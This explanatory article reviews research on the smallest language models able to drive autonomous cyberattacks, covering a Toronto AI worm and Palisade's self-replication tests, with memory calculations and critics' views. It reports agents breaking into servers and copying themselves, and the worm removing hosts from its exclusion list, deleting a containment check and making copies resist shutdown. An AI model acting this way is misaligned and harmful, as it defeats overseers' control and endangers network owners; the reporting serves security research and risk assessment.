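# The smallest AI model that can carry out an autonomous cyberattack

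## What counts as an autonomous attack, and how a model's size is measured

An autonomous cyberattack is a break-in in which software chooses its own steps once a person has launched it. Researchers now build such software around large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The biggest models run in data centres, where the companies that own them can see what their customers do. Smaller ones fit on a single graphics processor (GPU), and a few fit on ordinary consumer hardware. Laboratories have already demonstrated a computer worm that ran on one data-centre GPU, and an agent that broke into machines and installed copies of itself on them. It is harder to say how much smaller the model could be.

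The smallest model that can carry out an autonomous attack depends on the task. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) set a model with 35 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) against a deliberately vulnerable server. The model took full administrative control in 36% of the 25 runs where it did not refuse, but in none of those runs did it achieve the goal of getting a working copy of itself running on the server. It was therefore big enough to take over the server but failed to replicate itself, an attack that begins with the same steps. Size was not the whole reason for the failure, because a successor with the same number of parameters did produce working copies in a minority of runs.

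### What makes an attack autonomous

*CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to AI tools for security work, distinguishes automation, in which software carries out tasks that someone defined beforehand, from autonomy, in which it adapts to situations that nobody programmed in. WannaCry, the worm that hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, ran without a human operator, but it was automated rather than autonomous because it could only try the attack its makers had built into it. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) proposes six levels of autonomy, from level 0, with no tools at all, to level 5, where AI handles every security task in all conditions. The paper describes level 5 as an aspiration.

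The experiments use a less demanding definition, under which an autonomous intrusion means gaining unauthorised access to a computer with no human choosing the steps after launch. This still excludes some serious attacks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an espionage campaign, disclosed by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, in which Anthropic's Claude Code agent performed 80–90% of the operations. People still stepped in at four to six decision points per campaign. Those decisions matter for measurement because they may be the ones a small model would get wrong.

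A language model only writes text, so it cannot break into anything by itself. It needs a harness, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness runs the commands the model writes, adds the results to the model's input, and repeats the process. Every experiment therefore measures the model and harness together, while a figure such as "27 billion parameters" describes only the model.

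### Five levels of task

The least demanding task is writing a single script on request. A person names the flaw, the model returns code, and the person decides what to do with it. This is not autonomous, but autonomous attacks require the same skill. When the worm built by Guan and colleagues failed to exploit a machine, it was usually because the model had chosen a suitable technique but written malformed code.

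In a capture-the-flag task, the agent works alone on a puzzle. It must find a hidden string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and finding it proves that the agent solved the exercise. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (Nordio and Lotto, 2026) lists the usual subjects as web flaws, cryptography, taking compiled programs apart, and exploiting them. These tasks suit researchers because they repeat exactly and have a clear right answer, but they are tidier than real networks. The paper's tasks come from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students.

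Gaining root access on one vulnerable machine comes closer to what most people mean by hacking. Root access is full administrative control, and the Windows equivalent is called SYSTEM. Two papers can both report "root" for tasks of quite different difficulty. In Guan and colleagues' setup, the agent first gets a foothold, which lets it run some commands on the machine, and then raises its privileges until it has full control. In Air and colleagues' setup, the agent typically extracts login details through a flawed web application, logs in and checks that it has root-level rights. Each of their targets had a single low-difficulty flaw and no defences.

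A worm is a program that does this repeatedly across a network, installing itself on each captured machine and continuing from there. The copies need not include the language model. A captured camera or office PC can run the harness and send prompts to a model on another machine. In the main experiments of Guan and colleagues, every copy of the worm used a shared pool of GPUs. The researchers tested separately whether the worm could install the model on a new host.

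Self-replication with the model's own parameters removes that dependence. An agent self-replicates when it installs a working copy of itself on another machine, and for Air and colleagues the copy has to include the parameters, the harness and the instructions. They counted a run as a success only when the new copy answered requests, so the agent also had to set up inference (running a trained model to produce output) on the captured machine. In a stricter test, the copy then had to attack the next machine. Closed commercial models cannot copy their own parameters because they have no access to them. When Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models, those models copied the parameters of an open model instead.

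A model can reach one of these levels without doing everything the lower levels require. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues in which a 32-billion-parameter model replicated itself in 70% of attempts without breaking into anything, because it had been given direct access to the target.

Whether a model "can" carry out an attack also depends on how many attempts it gets. One of the small models that Nordio and Lotto tested solved 25% of its tasks on a single attempt and 41% when given five attempts at each. The second figure matters more for an attacker who can easily retry. Zero working copies in 25 runs also doesn't show that a model can't make one, because at 95% confidence the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%.

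### From parameters to memory

"Small" has no fixed meaning either. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, counted as a large model in 2019, as Nordio and Lotto point out, but many models that people now call small are bigger. They define a small language model by the hardware it has to fit on. This definition is more stable than a parameter count, and applying it requires calculating how much memory a model needs.

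The memory that the parameters occupy follows from a simple formula, which Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Memory Calculator* also uses:

bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Eight billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 128 billion bits. Dividing by 8 gives 16 billion bytes, or 16 GB. The rest of the table is calculated the same way.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
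| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 27 billion parameters | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |

(Some tools count in GiB, units of 2³⁰ bytes, and show the 16 GB as 14.9 GiB. The memory is the same.)

Moving right along a row shows the effect of quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's parameters with fewer bits each. The number of parameters stays the same, but each becomes less precise. Real quantized models are somewhat larger than the formula predicts, because developers usually leave part of the model at higher precision. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters, of which about 19.1 billion are stored at 4.25 bits. Those take up 10.2 GB. If the other 1.8 billion are stored at 16 bits, they add 3.6 GB. The total of 13.8 GB matches the 12.8 GiB that OpenAI reports, whereas storing every parameter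 at 4 bits would take only 10.5 GB.

Distillation also saves memory, by training a separate model with fewer parameters on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model may learn some of the larger one's skill, and developers can quantize it as well. A parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to the hardware a model needs. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits both need 16 GB of memory.

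### Why a running agent needs more

The table covers only the parameters. A running model also needs memory for its context (the text it is working with) and for the software that runs it. The University of Virginia's *Calculating GPU Memory Requirements* suggests adding 20% for the software and its temporary working values, which brings the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits from 13.5 to 16.2 GB.

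The memory needed for context is harder to plan for because it grows with each token. A model stores intermediate values for every token it reads or writes, in what engineers call the key-value cache, so that it does not have to recompute them at each step. Sebastian Raschka's *kv cache calculations* calculates the cache's size for Qwen3 8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model has 36 layers, each storing 8 pairs of 128-number lists at 2 bytes per number, which comes to 147,456 bytes per token. A short question therefore needs little memory, but 32,768 tokens need 4.8 GB, more than the 4 GB that the model's parameters take at 4 bits each.

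Agents reach such lengths because the harness appends each command's output to the context, where much of it stays after it has stopped being useful. In *SideQuest*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) measured this in web-research agents, whose contexts often exceeded 100,000 tokens. At that length, Qwen3 8B would need 14.7 GB of cache, nearly as much memory as its parameters take up at 16 bits. Logs, scan results and failed attempts accumulate in the same way when an agent breaks into a network. Short exercises accumulate much less. In Nordio and Lotto's basic setup, the larger of their two models used about 2,700 tokens per task, or roughly 150 MB of cache at Raschka's rate for that model. A machine with enough memory to run a model on a capture-the-flag puzzle may therefore not have enough to run it through a long intrusion.

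How fast the cache grows also depends on the model's design, and sometimes hardly at all on its size. Qwen3-Next has 80 billion parameters but adds one sixth as much cache per token as Qwen3 8B, because only 12 of its 48 layers add to the cache with each token. The Qwen3.5 models, two of which Air and colleagues tested, also mix layers that do this with layers that don't.

### Total and active parameters

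Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the full name of the model that took control of the server but never copied itself. "35B" means it has 35 billion parameters in total, and "A3B" means about 3 billion of them are active. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token but normally keeps all of them in memory.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts in each layer and uses four at a time. The computation per token depends on the active parameters, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, so a 35B-A3B model needs roughly as much as a 3-billion-parameter one. But all the experts have to be kept in memory, because the next token may go to different ones. *Tying the Loop* (2026) treats this as a basic drawback of the design and tries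 to reduce it by letting layers share experts.

At 16 bits, the 35B-A3B model takes 70 GB of memory, while a dense 3-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token, takes 6 GB. At 4 bits, they take 17.5 GB and 1.5 GB. Compared with a dense 27-billion-parameter model, the 35B-A3B does about a ninth of the computing per token but needs 4 GB more memory at 4 bits. Which of those two is smaller depends on whether the machine is short of speed or memory. Headlines about a "3B-active" model that can hack leave out the total parameter count, which determines whether the model fits in memory.

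### Why it matters where the model runs

Companies that sell access to closed models run them on their own servers, so every request passes through those servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes how this lets companies check who their customers are, monitor for misuse and enforce rules on acceptable use, including by closing accounts. Companies can also change the model. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the earlier version.

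None of this applies to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. The model runs on the user's own computer, so no provider sees the requests and there is no account to ban. Casper and colleagues judge that filters supplied alongside the model are trivial to switch off. Refusals last longer, because training builds them into the parameters. The largest model that Air and colleagues tested, with 122 billion parameters, refused in 77 of 124 runs. But anyone who has the parameters can retrain them, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but no one can recall the copies that people already have.

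The developer's last real chance to act is before release. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open models, OpenAI retrained a private copy for cyberattack skills, and its advisers concluded that even this version stayed below the company's "High" threshold for cyber risk. Guan and colleagues object to evaluations that treat retraining as the worst case. Their worm used an unmodified open-weight model, and they credit its success to the harness, which anyone can build after release and no pre-release test can fully anticipate.

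## A worm that ran on one data-centre GPU

Nicolas Papernot's laboratory at the University of Toronto published the results of its worm experiment in June 2026. Public attention had gone to the largest commercial models, and Guan and colleagues wanted to test a common assumption in the policy debate that smaller open-weight models were too weak to be a serious threat. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer 'worms' with AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, notes that many experts doubted such models could drive a self-replicating worm. The Toronto worm spread using a free model that nobody had retrained. The team has kept the model's name secret, so it is hard to say how small it was.

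### The test network

The researchers built a fictional company network, FakeCorp, out of 33 virtual machines (simulated computers that behave like separate physical ones). The network had 25 Linux servers and workstations, four Windows servers and four imitation devices: a printer, a camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor. The researchers planted at least one weakness in every machine. Some were published flaws in particular software versions, including the flaw that WannaCry used. Others were general mistakes, such as a default password or a service left open to the whole network. An attacker can't download a ready-made attack for these general mistakes.

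The researchers ran the worm 15 times, each time for seven days with no human involvement. Each run began on one machine that they had already given to the worm, which had no information about the rest of the network.

An attack counted as a success only if the worm found the planted weakness on a machine, gained full administrative control and then launched a copy of itself there. A worm can often copy itself with less than full control, but the researchers required full control because this tests whether the model can carry an attack through several steps. Because the worm could change its own code, they did not rely on its logs alone. They also inspected the machines after each run, and reported only what both the logs and the inspections supported.

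### What the worm achieved

On an average run, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and put a working copy on 20.4 of them.

| Stage | Machines per run (average) | Share of the 33 | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness correctly identified | 31.3 | 95% | 82% |
| Full control gained | 23.1 | 70% | 44% |
| Copy of the worm launched | 20.4 | 62% | 88% |

The last column counts attempts instead of machines, and each rate seems to apply only to attempts that passed the previous stage. The paper's machine-by-machine results add up to 337 successful takeovers in 996 attempts, or 34%. That is close to 36%, the product of the 82% and 44% rates.

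About two in three attempts failed, but the worm still took over 70% of the network because it could keep trying. When one copy failed against a machine, another could try again later, possibly with a different approach, and only one had to succeed. The worm took over one machine in all 15 attempts, but succeeded only once in 54 attempts against the machine with the flaw behind the 2017 Equifax data breach. The WannaCry flaw gave it control in 8 of 30 attempts. In one representative run, the worm reached 27 machines through five generations of copies, slowing down as only the difficult machines remained.

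Press reports often give a figure higher than 70%. Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm*, wrote that the worm broke into nearly three-quarters of the machines on the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* gives 73.8% of the test network. The 73.8% comes from the paper, but it matches the share of machines taken over among those where the worm had found the weakness (23.1 of 31.3). The Hacker News' *Researchers build self-replicating AI* (2026) is closer to this reading, describing the figure as a share of the hosts the worm actively targeted. Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* gives 62%, which is the share of all 33 machines that were running a copy of the worm.

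### Where the model failed

The failures are more useful than the totals for the question of size. In 66% of the failed takeovers, the model found the right weakness and picked a suitable technique, but the attack code it wrote was malformed. Sometimes it got the syntax or a tool's settings wrong, and sometimes it got an early step to work but failed to carry the result into the next one. In another 25%, the model knew the kind of weakness but couldn't find exactly where it was. The remaining 9% had other causes, such as using the attempt on a different weakness that didn't lead to a takeover.

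These percentages are approximate, because the team used another language model to read the command histories and sort the failures into categories. But the category with 66% of the failures is so far ahead of the rest that it would still be the largest even if the model missorted a fair number of them.

The model was much better at some kinds of attack than others. Once it had found the weakness, it succeeded 72% of the time at raising its privileges on a Linux machine it could already use, and 63% of the time against flawed network services. Its rates for web applications, Windows machines and stolen passwords were all between 34% and 49%. Guan and colleagues point out that Linux services dominate the public hacking exercises that researchers use to develop agents. Web applications are less predictable, so the model had to work out the structure of an unfamiliar site from its responses,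 and it often wasted steps on pages it had invented. On Windows it had to use text commands for tasks that most of its training data probably described as clicking through menus. The password attacks depended partly on luck, since the worm first had to find the right password on another machine.

Failures at the earlier stage were similar. When the model didn't identify a weakness, it had usually hallucinated one or focused too long on an ordinary service that was working properly.

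The researchers attribute most of this to the limits of a single-GPU model of its generation. If they are right, a smaller model would probably still have a reasonable idea of what to try, but most of its attacks would fail because it wrote them incorrectly. This is a guess, because the team reports results for only one model, and its data don't show how quickly success would fall as the model shrank. The high success rate for copying is even less informative about the model alone, because the harness supplied know-how that the model lacked. Without that help, the model had kept making errors at this stage during development.

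### Flaws disclosed after the model's training

A model can learn in training only about flaws that were public when its developer collected the data. To test whether this limited the worm, the researchers included three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after their model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). Two of the flaws let someone with limited access to a machine become its administrator, and the worm succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts on those. The third allowed a break-in over the network, and the worm succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts.

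The model had never come across these flaws, but its success rate on them was higher than the 34% for the experiment as a whole because the harness gave it published information about them, including public instructions for exploiting the first two. One of those two was also unusually reliable to exploit, and it accounts for 15 successes in 17 attempts. The test therefore measured whether the model could apply published instructions to a particular machine, not whether it could discover a flaw. Guan and colleagues state that their worm does not exploit zero-days, which are flaws that nobody has yet disclosed.

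In this experiment, ordinary software could make up for knowledge the model lacked, so a model with fewer parameters may not be a worse attacker just because it remembers fewer flaws. The authors even call the harness, not the model, the binding constraint. But looking things up didn't fix badly written attack code.

### An easy network, and what critics made of it

FakeCorp's network was very favourable to a worm. Every machine was vulnerable, whereas a real network mixes weak machines with well-maintained ones. The network was flat, meaning that each machine could reach all the others. It had no antivirus software, active firewalls or other defences that might have interfered. The researchers chose these conditions to study how well the worm reasoned about a target once it had one. They did not test whether it could pick out a few weak machines among many strong ones, or keep going while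 defenders were trying to remove it.

Most of the published criticism is about whether the worm would work on real, defended networks. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science that the work was "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". He doubted that the attack would work reliably even on a minimally defended company network. Trevor Horwitz, the security chief of the company TrustNet, told TechTarget that real networks are full of old systems, inconsistent settings and security tools, all of which hinder a worm. Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded the security-testing company Dvuln, told Goldman that monitoring and login barriers could change the outcome dramatically, but he still regarded the research as an important warning sign.

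Dan Lahav, who runs the AI security company Irregular, told the New York Times, in the report that The Star carried, that AI systems are clumsy and do strange things that can set off defences. The failure data give this some support. Two in three of the worm's attempts failed, and on FakeCorp those failures only wasted time. On a defended network, a failed attempt could alert someone, so the persistence that made up for the model's weaknesses would also make the worm more likely to be detected.

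The team had already acknowledged the artificial conditions in the paper. It argues there that they limit how far anyone can call this prototype a finished weapon, but do not affect the finding that such a worm is possible. It also argues that most real attacks rely on known flaws, outdated software and bad settings, which the worm exploited. This seems a fair defence of the paper's main claim, but a weaker defence of some things said about the paper afterwards. Papernot told the New York Times that stopping such a worm would take a perfectly secure system, but his team wrote in its published answers to questions that even basic segmentation, which divides a network into parts that can't freely reach each other, would substantially limit the worm's spread.

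Others thought the result was more important than the critics allowed. In Goldman's article, Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, called it "bigger than Mythos" because the Toronto worm needed only a generic model that anyone can download. Claude Mythos is so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations. An opinion piece in TechRadar, *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks*, objects to the word "breakthrough" because people who follow the criminal underground had seen this coming, but it accepts that the paper proves such a worm can be built.

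### Whether the worm could bring its own model

"Single GPU" refers to the memory that one copy of the model needs, not the hardware used for each run. The 15 parallel runs shared a pool of 30 GPUs, which works out at two per run and enough capacity for about ten requests at once. The researchers designated five of the 33 machines as GPU hosts, but in the main runs those machines had no physical GPU. The worm could take them over and launch copies of itself there, but the model still ran in the shared pool.

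The team tested the missing step separately. It attached real GPUs to the five machines and gave the worm administrator passwords so that it didn't have to break in. The worm installed the model and launched a copy that used it in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). It launched an ordinary copy, without its own model, in 30 of 32. Most of the difference came from having to install and configure the extra software that a running model needs. With only 32 attempts, the true success rate for installing the model could plausibly be between about 51% and 82%.

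iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* describes the worm as carrying a copy of its model with it. That is accurate for the separate test but not for the 15 runs that produced the headline results. The researchers demonstrated the break-in and the installation, but did not report a run in which the worm broke into a GPU machine, installed the model and then continued attacking with it.

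The paper argues that the shared pool did not inflate the number of machines captured, because a copy that fails to install the model can use one already running elsewhere. This is reasonable as long as the GPU running that model stays available and can handle the load. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who began with a single GPU could face a bottleneck, and that the worm might then spread more slowly than in the experiment.

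### Containment, and the decision to publish

The researchers kept the virtual machines cut off from the internet and put the controls that enforced this on the host computers, where the worm could not reach them. This proved sensible, because the worm weakened other safeguards without being instructed to. Its code included a list of addresses it was not supposed to attack, and on several occasions it removed a machine from the list so that it could attack that machine. It also deleted a check meant to stop copies from starting outside the lab, after a bug in the check had prevented some copies from starting inside it. In two runs, also without instruction, it set its copies to restart if anyone stopped them.

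In one run, the researchers accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm. The worm found the file, shared the passwords among its copies and began spreading much faster. After 80 hours the researchers tried to shut down every copy by hand, but they missed one, and the worm spread across the network again from that copy. The outbreak stayed inside the test network, and the team excluded the run from its results. The run still shows that a worm's success can depend more on what it finds than on how capable its model is.

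To keep others from repeating the work, Guan and colleagues withheld the code, the model's name and much of the harness's design. They also chose not to give the worm any ability to hide. Before publication, they shared their findings with Canadian science, security and defence bodies and asked how to disclose them without helping attackers. They are working with the university to set up a way for vetted researchers to request access for defensive work.

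They argue that criminals and state hackers are probably working on the same thing, so not publishing would mainly have kept defenders uninformed. Bresge (2026), in *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*, reports the same reasoning, along with Papernot's broader case for openness. Papernot wants independent testing so that the public doesn't have to take AI companies at their word. His own team's secrecy creates a smaller version of that problem, since outsiders without vetted access can't repeat the experiment. Withholding the details still seems justified given what they would make possible, but it leaves a gap in the evidence about how small a model can carry out an attack.

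### How large the model might have been

The team has disclosed a few facts about the model. It is an open-weight model published in 2025, and in quantized form it fits on an Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. That is enough to calculate an upper limit. At 4 bits per parameter, 80 GB holds

80 billion bytes × 8 ÷ 4 = 160 billion parameters.

At 8 bits the limit would be 80 billion parameters, though the true maximum is lower at both precisions. Adding the 20% that the University of Virginia recommends for software would lower the 4-bit limit to about 133 billion, and the context for several simultaneous requests would lower it further. These limits apply to total parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model could have had far fewer active ones.

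A lower limit on the model's size is harder to establish. The paper describes the model as "quantized to fit on a single GPU", which suggests that it would not have fitted at full precision. At 16 bits, 80 GB holds 40 billion parameters, so the model would have had roughly that many or more. But the wording is too loose to prove this, and the experiment is compatible with a wide range of sizes.

Calling the worm's model "small" makes sense in comparison with the largest commercial models, but the word can mislead readers about the hardware it needs. The team writes of "small, free AI models", and iTnews and Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* repeat the adjective. Live Science says the model runs on "normal computers", which is wrong if it means the machines most people own, since 80 GB is far more memory than an ordinary PC's graphics card has. The Star reports more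 accurately that the worm can attack laptops, printers and cameras but cannot operate without finding a more powerful machine. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* instead calls the model undisclosed but freely available.

The experiment shows that a model of at most 160 billion parameters, and probably somewhat fewer, can drive a worm through a network of vulnerable and undefended machines. It is not evidence about models with 8 billion parameters, or even 27 billion. The model also may not have to fit on one GPU. In *Hackers' new weapon could soon hide in your smart home* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Papernot said that Anthropic's October 2026 research was new because it split a model across several cheap devices, which reduces the memory each machine needs without making the model smaller.

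## Models of 27 to 122 billion parameters that copied themselves

A month before the Toronto paper, the security research lab Palisade Research published an experiment in which it named the models and gave results for each one. Four of them were open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 27 to 122 billion parameters. Three of those four broke into a server and left a working copy of themselves on it.

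Earlier studies had tested parts of this. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test what an agent would need to do to spread: obtain resources, get hold of a model's parameters, install them on a new machine and stay there. RepliBench scored these parts separately. The five leading models tested succeeded at many of them, but the team concluded that the models posed no credible threat yet. Pan and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model that completed the whole copying process, but it started with access to the target. The Palisade experiment, run by Air and colleagues, required agents to break in before copying themselves.

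The experiments tested only whether a model could copy itself when told to, not whether it would try without being told. The UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, according to the paper.

### Eight steps to a working copy

Each run used a GPU server with two separate environments joined by a private network. One held the agent and its model, and the other held a web application with one planted flaw. The researchers built four such applications, each with a different common type of flaw, and compared the models on the first.

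Each run had eight milestones. The first four covered the break-in: finding the application, getting a username and password out of it, logging in to the server, and confirming root access. The other four covered the copying: finding the model's files, transferring them, starting the inference software, and getting an answer from the new copy. A run succeeded only if it reached the eighth milestone.

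With the open-weight models, the agent that broke in had to start a second agent to do the copying, and many runs ended at this handoff. The researchers divided the work because one agent might have run out of context before finishing.

The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Root access | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 of 124 | 64% | 19% |
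| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 of 26 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 of 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 58% | 33% |

The researchers also tested commercial models, which copied the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 81% of its 36 runs, and GPT-5.4 in 33% of its 36. Those were the frontier models of early 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones. Among earlier models, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and GPT-5, from August 2025, in none.

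The older Claude models had more trouble copying themselves than breaking in. Claude Opus 4 gained root access in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. The target was so easy to break into that the Claude models gained root access at similar rates, though their success at copying themselves differed clearly.

### Why the 27B model beat the 122B one

The 27-billion-parameter model made working copies more often than the 122-billion-parameter model, although it gained root access in 58% of its runs, compared with 64% for the larger model. The larger model started the second agent in only 15 of the 30 runs where it gained root access, and nine of those 15 ended with a working copy. The smaller model started the second agent in 27 of 28 such runs. All 27 transferred the files, but 11 then failed to get the inference software running.

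The lead could be luck, because there were so few runs. The leading model copied itself in 16 of 48 runs and the other in 9 of 47, which gives 95% confidence intervals of about 22–47% and 10–33% for their true success rates. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would occur more than one time in ten.

The models also used different harnesses, which could affect the handoff between agents. The 122B model used a coding harness from OpenAI, while the smaller ones used a harness made for Qwen models. The 122B model also had more data to transfer, with files of about 119 GB, whereas the 27B model takes up 55.6 GB even at full precision, according to Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-27B*. Air and colleagues report that failures after the handoff usually came from transfers timing out or the context filling up.

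The 27B model has fewer parameters than the 122B model but uses more of them at a time. It is a dense model, so all 27 billion are active, compared with about 10 billion in the 122B model. By that measure it does about 2.7 times as much computing. It also belongs to a later release, and Willison quotes Qwen's claim that it beats the company's earlier 397-billion-parameter model on all major coding benchmarks. If that is right, it isn't surprising that it could keep up with a 122B model from the earlier release. The experiment can't show how much the active parameters and the later release each contributed, but it does show that total parameter count was a poor guide to which model would succeed.

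Refusals complicate the comparison further. On the first target, the 122B model refused in 62% of runs and the 27B model in 19%. Counting refusals as failures lowers their success rates to 7% and 27% respectively. That gap is too large to attribute to chance, but it partly reflects willingness rather than skill. The researchers used 22 versions of the instructions, and the wording affected whether a model refused, so excluding refusals may leave more runs with some versions than others. The 122B model's refusals also varied widely by target, from none in 114 runs against the second target to 327 in 421 runs against the third stage's targets.

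### Two models of the same size

The two 35B models make a cleaner comparison because they have the same number of total and active parameters and ran on the same type of GPU, with the same harness, against the same target. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made no working copies, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the next release, made four.

Those four copies are weak evidence by themselves. If the models were equally able, all four successes would still come from the newer one about 9% of the time. The root-access figures are much stronger evidence, because a rise from 9 of 25 runs to 25 of 31 is very unlikely to happen by chance. Most of the improvement came at one step, getting the login details out of the web application, which the older model managed in 10 of 25 runs and the newer one in 27 of 31. The older model also failed to find its own files in all nine runs where it gained root access.

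Training therefore changed what a model of a given size could do, so a minimum size measured on one generation of models may be too high for the next. The Toronto team's model dates from 2025, so its result may also overstate the size that newer models need.

The newer 35B model also makes it harder to rank the models' capability by size. It gained root access more often than the 27B model (81% against 58%) but made copies less often (13% against 33%), although both belong to the same generation and used the same harness. Which of the two is more capable depends on whether the task ends with the break-in or with a working copy. Like the 122B model, the 35B model often failed at the handoff, starting the second agent in only 10 of the 25 runs where it had root access.

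The 27B model and GPT-5.4 both scored 33%, but under different conditions, so the claim in Air and colleagues' abstract that the 27B model "matches" GPT-5.4 also needs care. GPT-5.4 had to install a much larger model than the 27B did, and it used a different harness without a second agent. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 20% and 50%.

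### Four machines in 2 hours 41 minutes

To test whether a copy that answers questions can also attack, the researchers saved the state of machines where the 122B model had installed itself, and launched the copies against new targets with different flaws. The copies produced further working copies in 9% of runs at the second stage and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. They gained root access in 94% and 96% of runs, and most failures came during the copying.

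These rates describe single steps, because the researchers restarted from a success each time. With only one attempt at each stage, a chain would get through all three about one time in a thousand (19% × 9% × 6%). A real worm could try again, as the Toronto one did, so its chances would be better.

In one experiment, the researchers rented four virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave the 27B model on the first machine a single instruction that contained no attack code. On each of the next three machines, the agent found and exploited a different flaw, installed the model and harness, and started a copy that attacked the next machine. Nobody restarted the chain, which took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 50 minutes per machine according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last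 copy was still working.

This shows that an unattended chain is possible, but one successful run is weak evidence of how often it would work. If each step had the 27B model's 33% success rate on the first target, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries. This is a rough estimate, because the other targets may have been easier or harder.

The researchers also set up each machine so that the target's name led to the next machine, and every machine had a GPU with 80 GB of memory, so the copies never had to search for somewhere they could run. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

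### Whether consumer hardware would be enough

The paper concludes that Qwen3.6-27B "runs on consumer-grade hardware", but the experiment used none. The 27B and both 35B models ran on an 80 GB Nvidia A100, and the four-machine chain used three A100s and a faster H100.

The claim relies on a threshold from the research group Epoch AI, which treats models of up to 40 billion parameters as small enough to run on a top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090. That card has 32 GB of memory. The 27B model takes 55.6 GB at full precision, so it does not fit. The 4-bit version that Willison tried takes 16.8 GB, which would leave about 15 GB for the context and the software.

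So the model can fit on a consumer card, but this doesn't show that it could carry out the attack there. Quantization may cause extra mistakes, and the card would have much less room than an A100 for the context of a long intrusion. Running out of context was already a common cause of failure on the larger GPUs. For self-replication, both the attacking machine and the captured one would need a card with enough memory.

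Epoch AI found that a model on one gaming graphics card could match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. This comparison used benchmark scores, including exam-style questions and users' ratings of chatbots, but not long agent tasks. Epoch AI warned that the real gap may be longer because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

Anthropic researchers later used much weaker hardware to see whether small models could spread across cheap household devices (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). They split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each and had 4 GB of memory (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer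 that runs my lights*). At that speed, the boxes would have produced fewer than 4,000 tokens in the time Palisade's chain took to cross three machines.

In a separate test on eight simulated Android devices, Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The only open-weight model to complete the whole process was GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials.

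In Palisade's test, a 27B model had already copied itself from end to end, but the task was different. Palisade's agents were installing a model on GPU servers, which are well suited to running one, while Anthropic's had to get a model working on imitation Android devices. The small models failed there even though the researchers had left the devices open, with no login to get past. Anthropic's result suggests that success on a GPU server may not carry over to other kinds of machine. It doesn't refute the claim about consumer cards, because a gaming PC is much closer to Palisade's servers than to a TV box.

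### An easy target, and what critics made of it

Palisade's server was easier to break into than most real ones. It had a single easy flaw and no defences, and its web application contained the server's login details, which real applications rarely expose in this way. An attacker who took over a real website would usually need further steps to reach the operating system underneath. The instructions also named the target, so the agent didn't have to find it.

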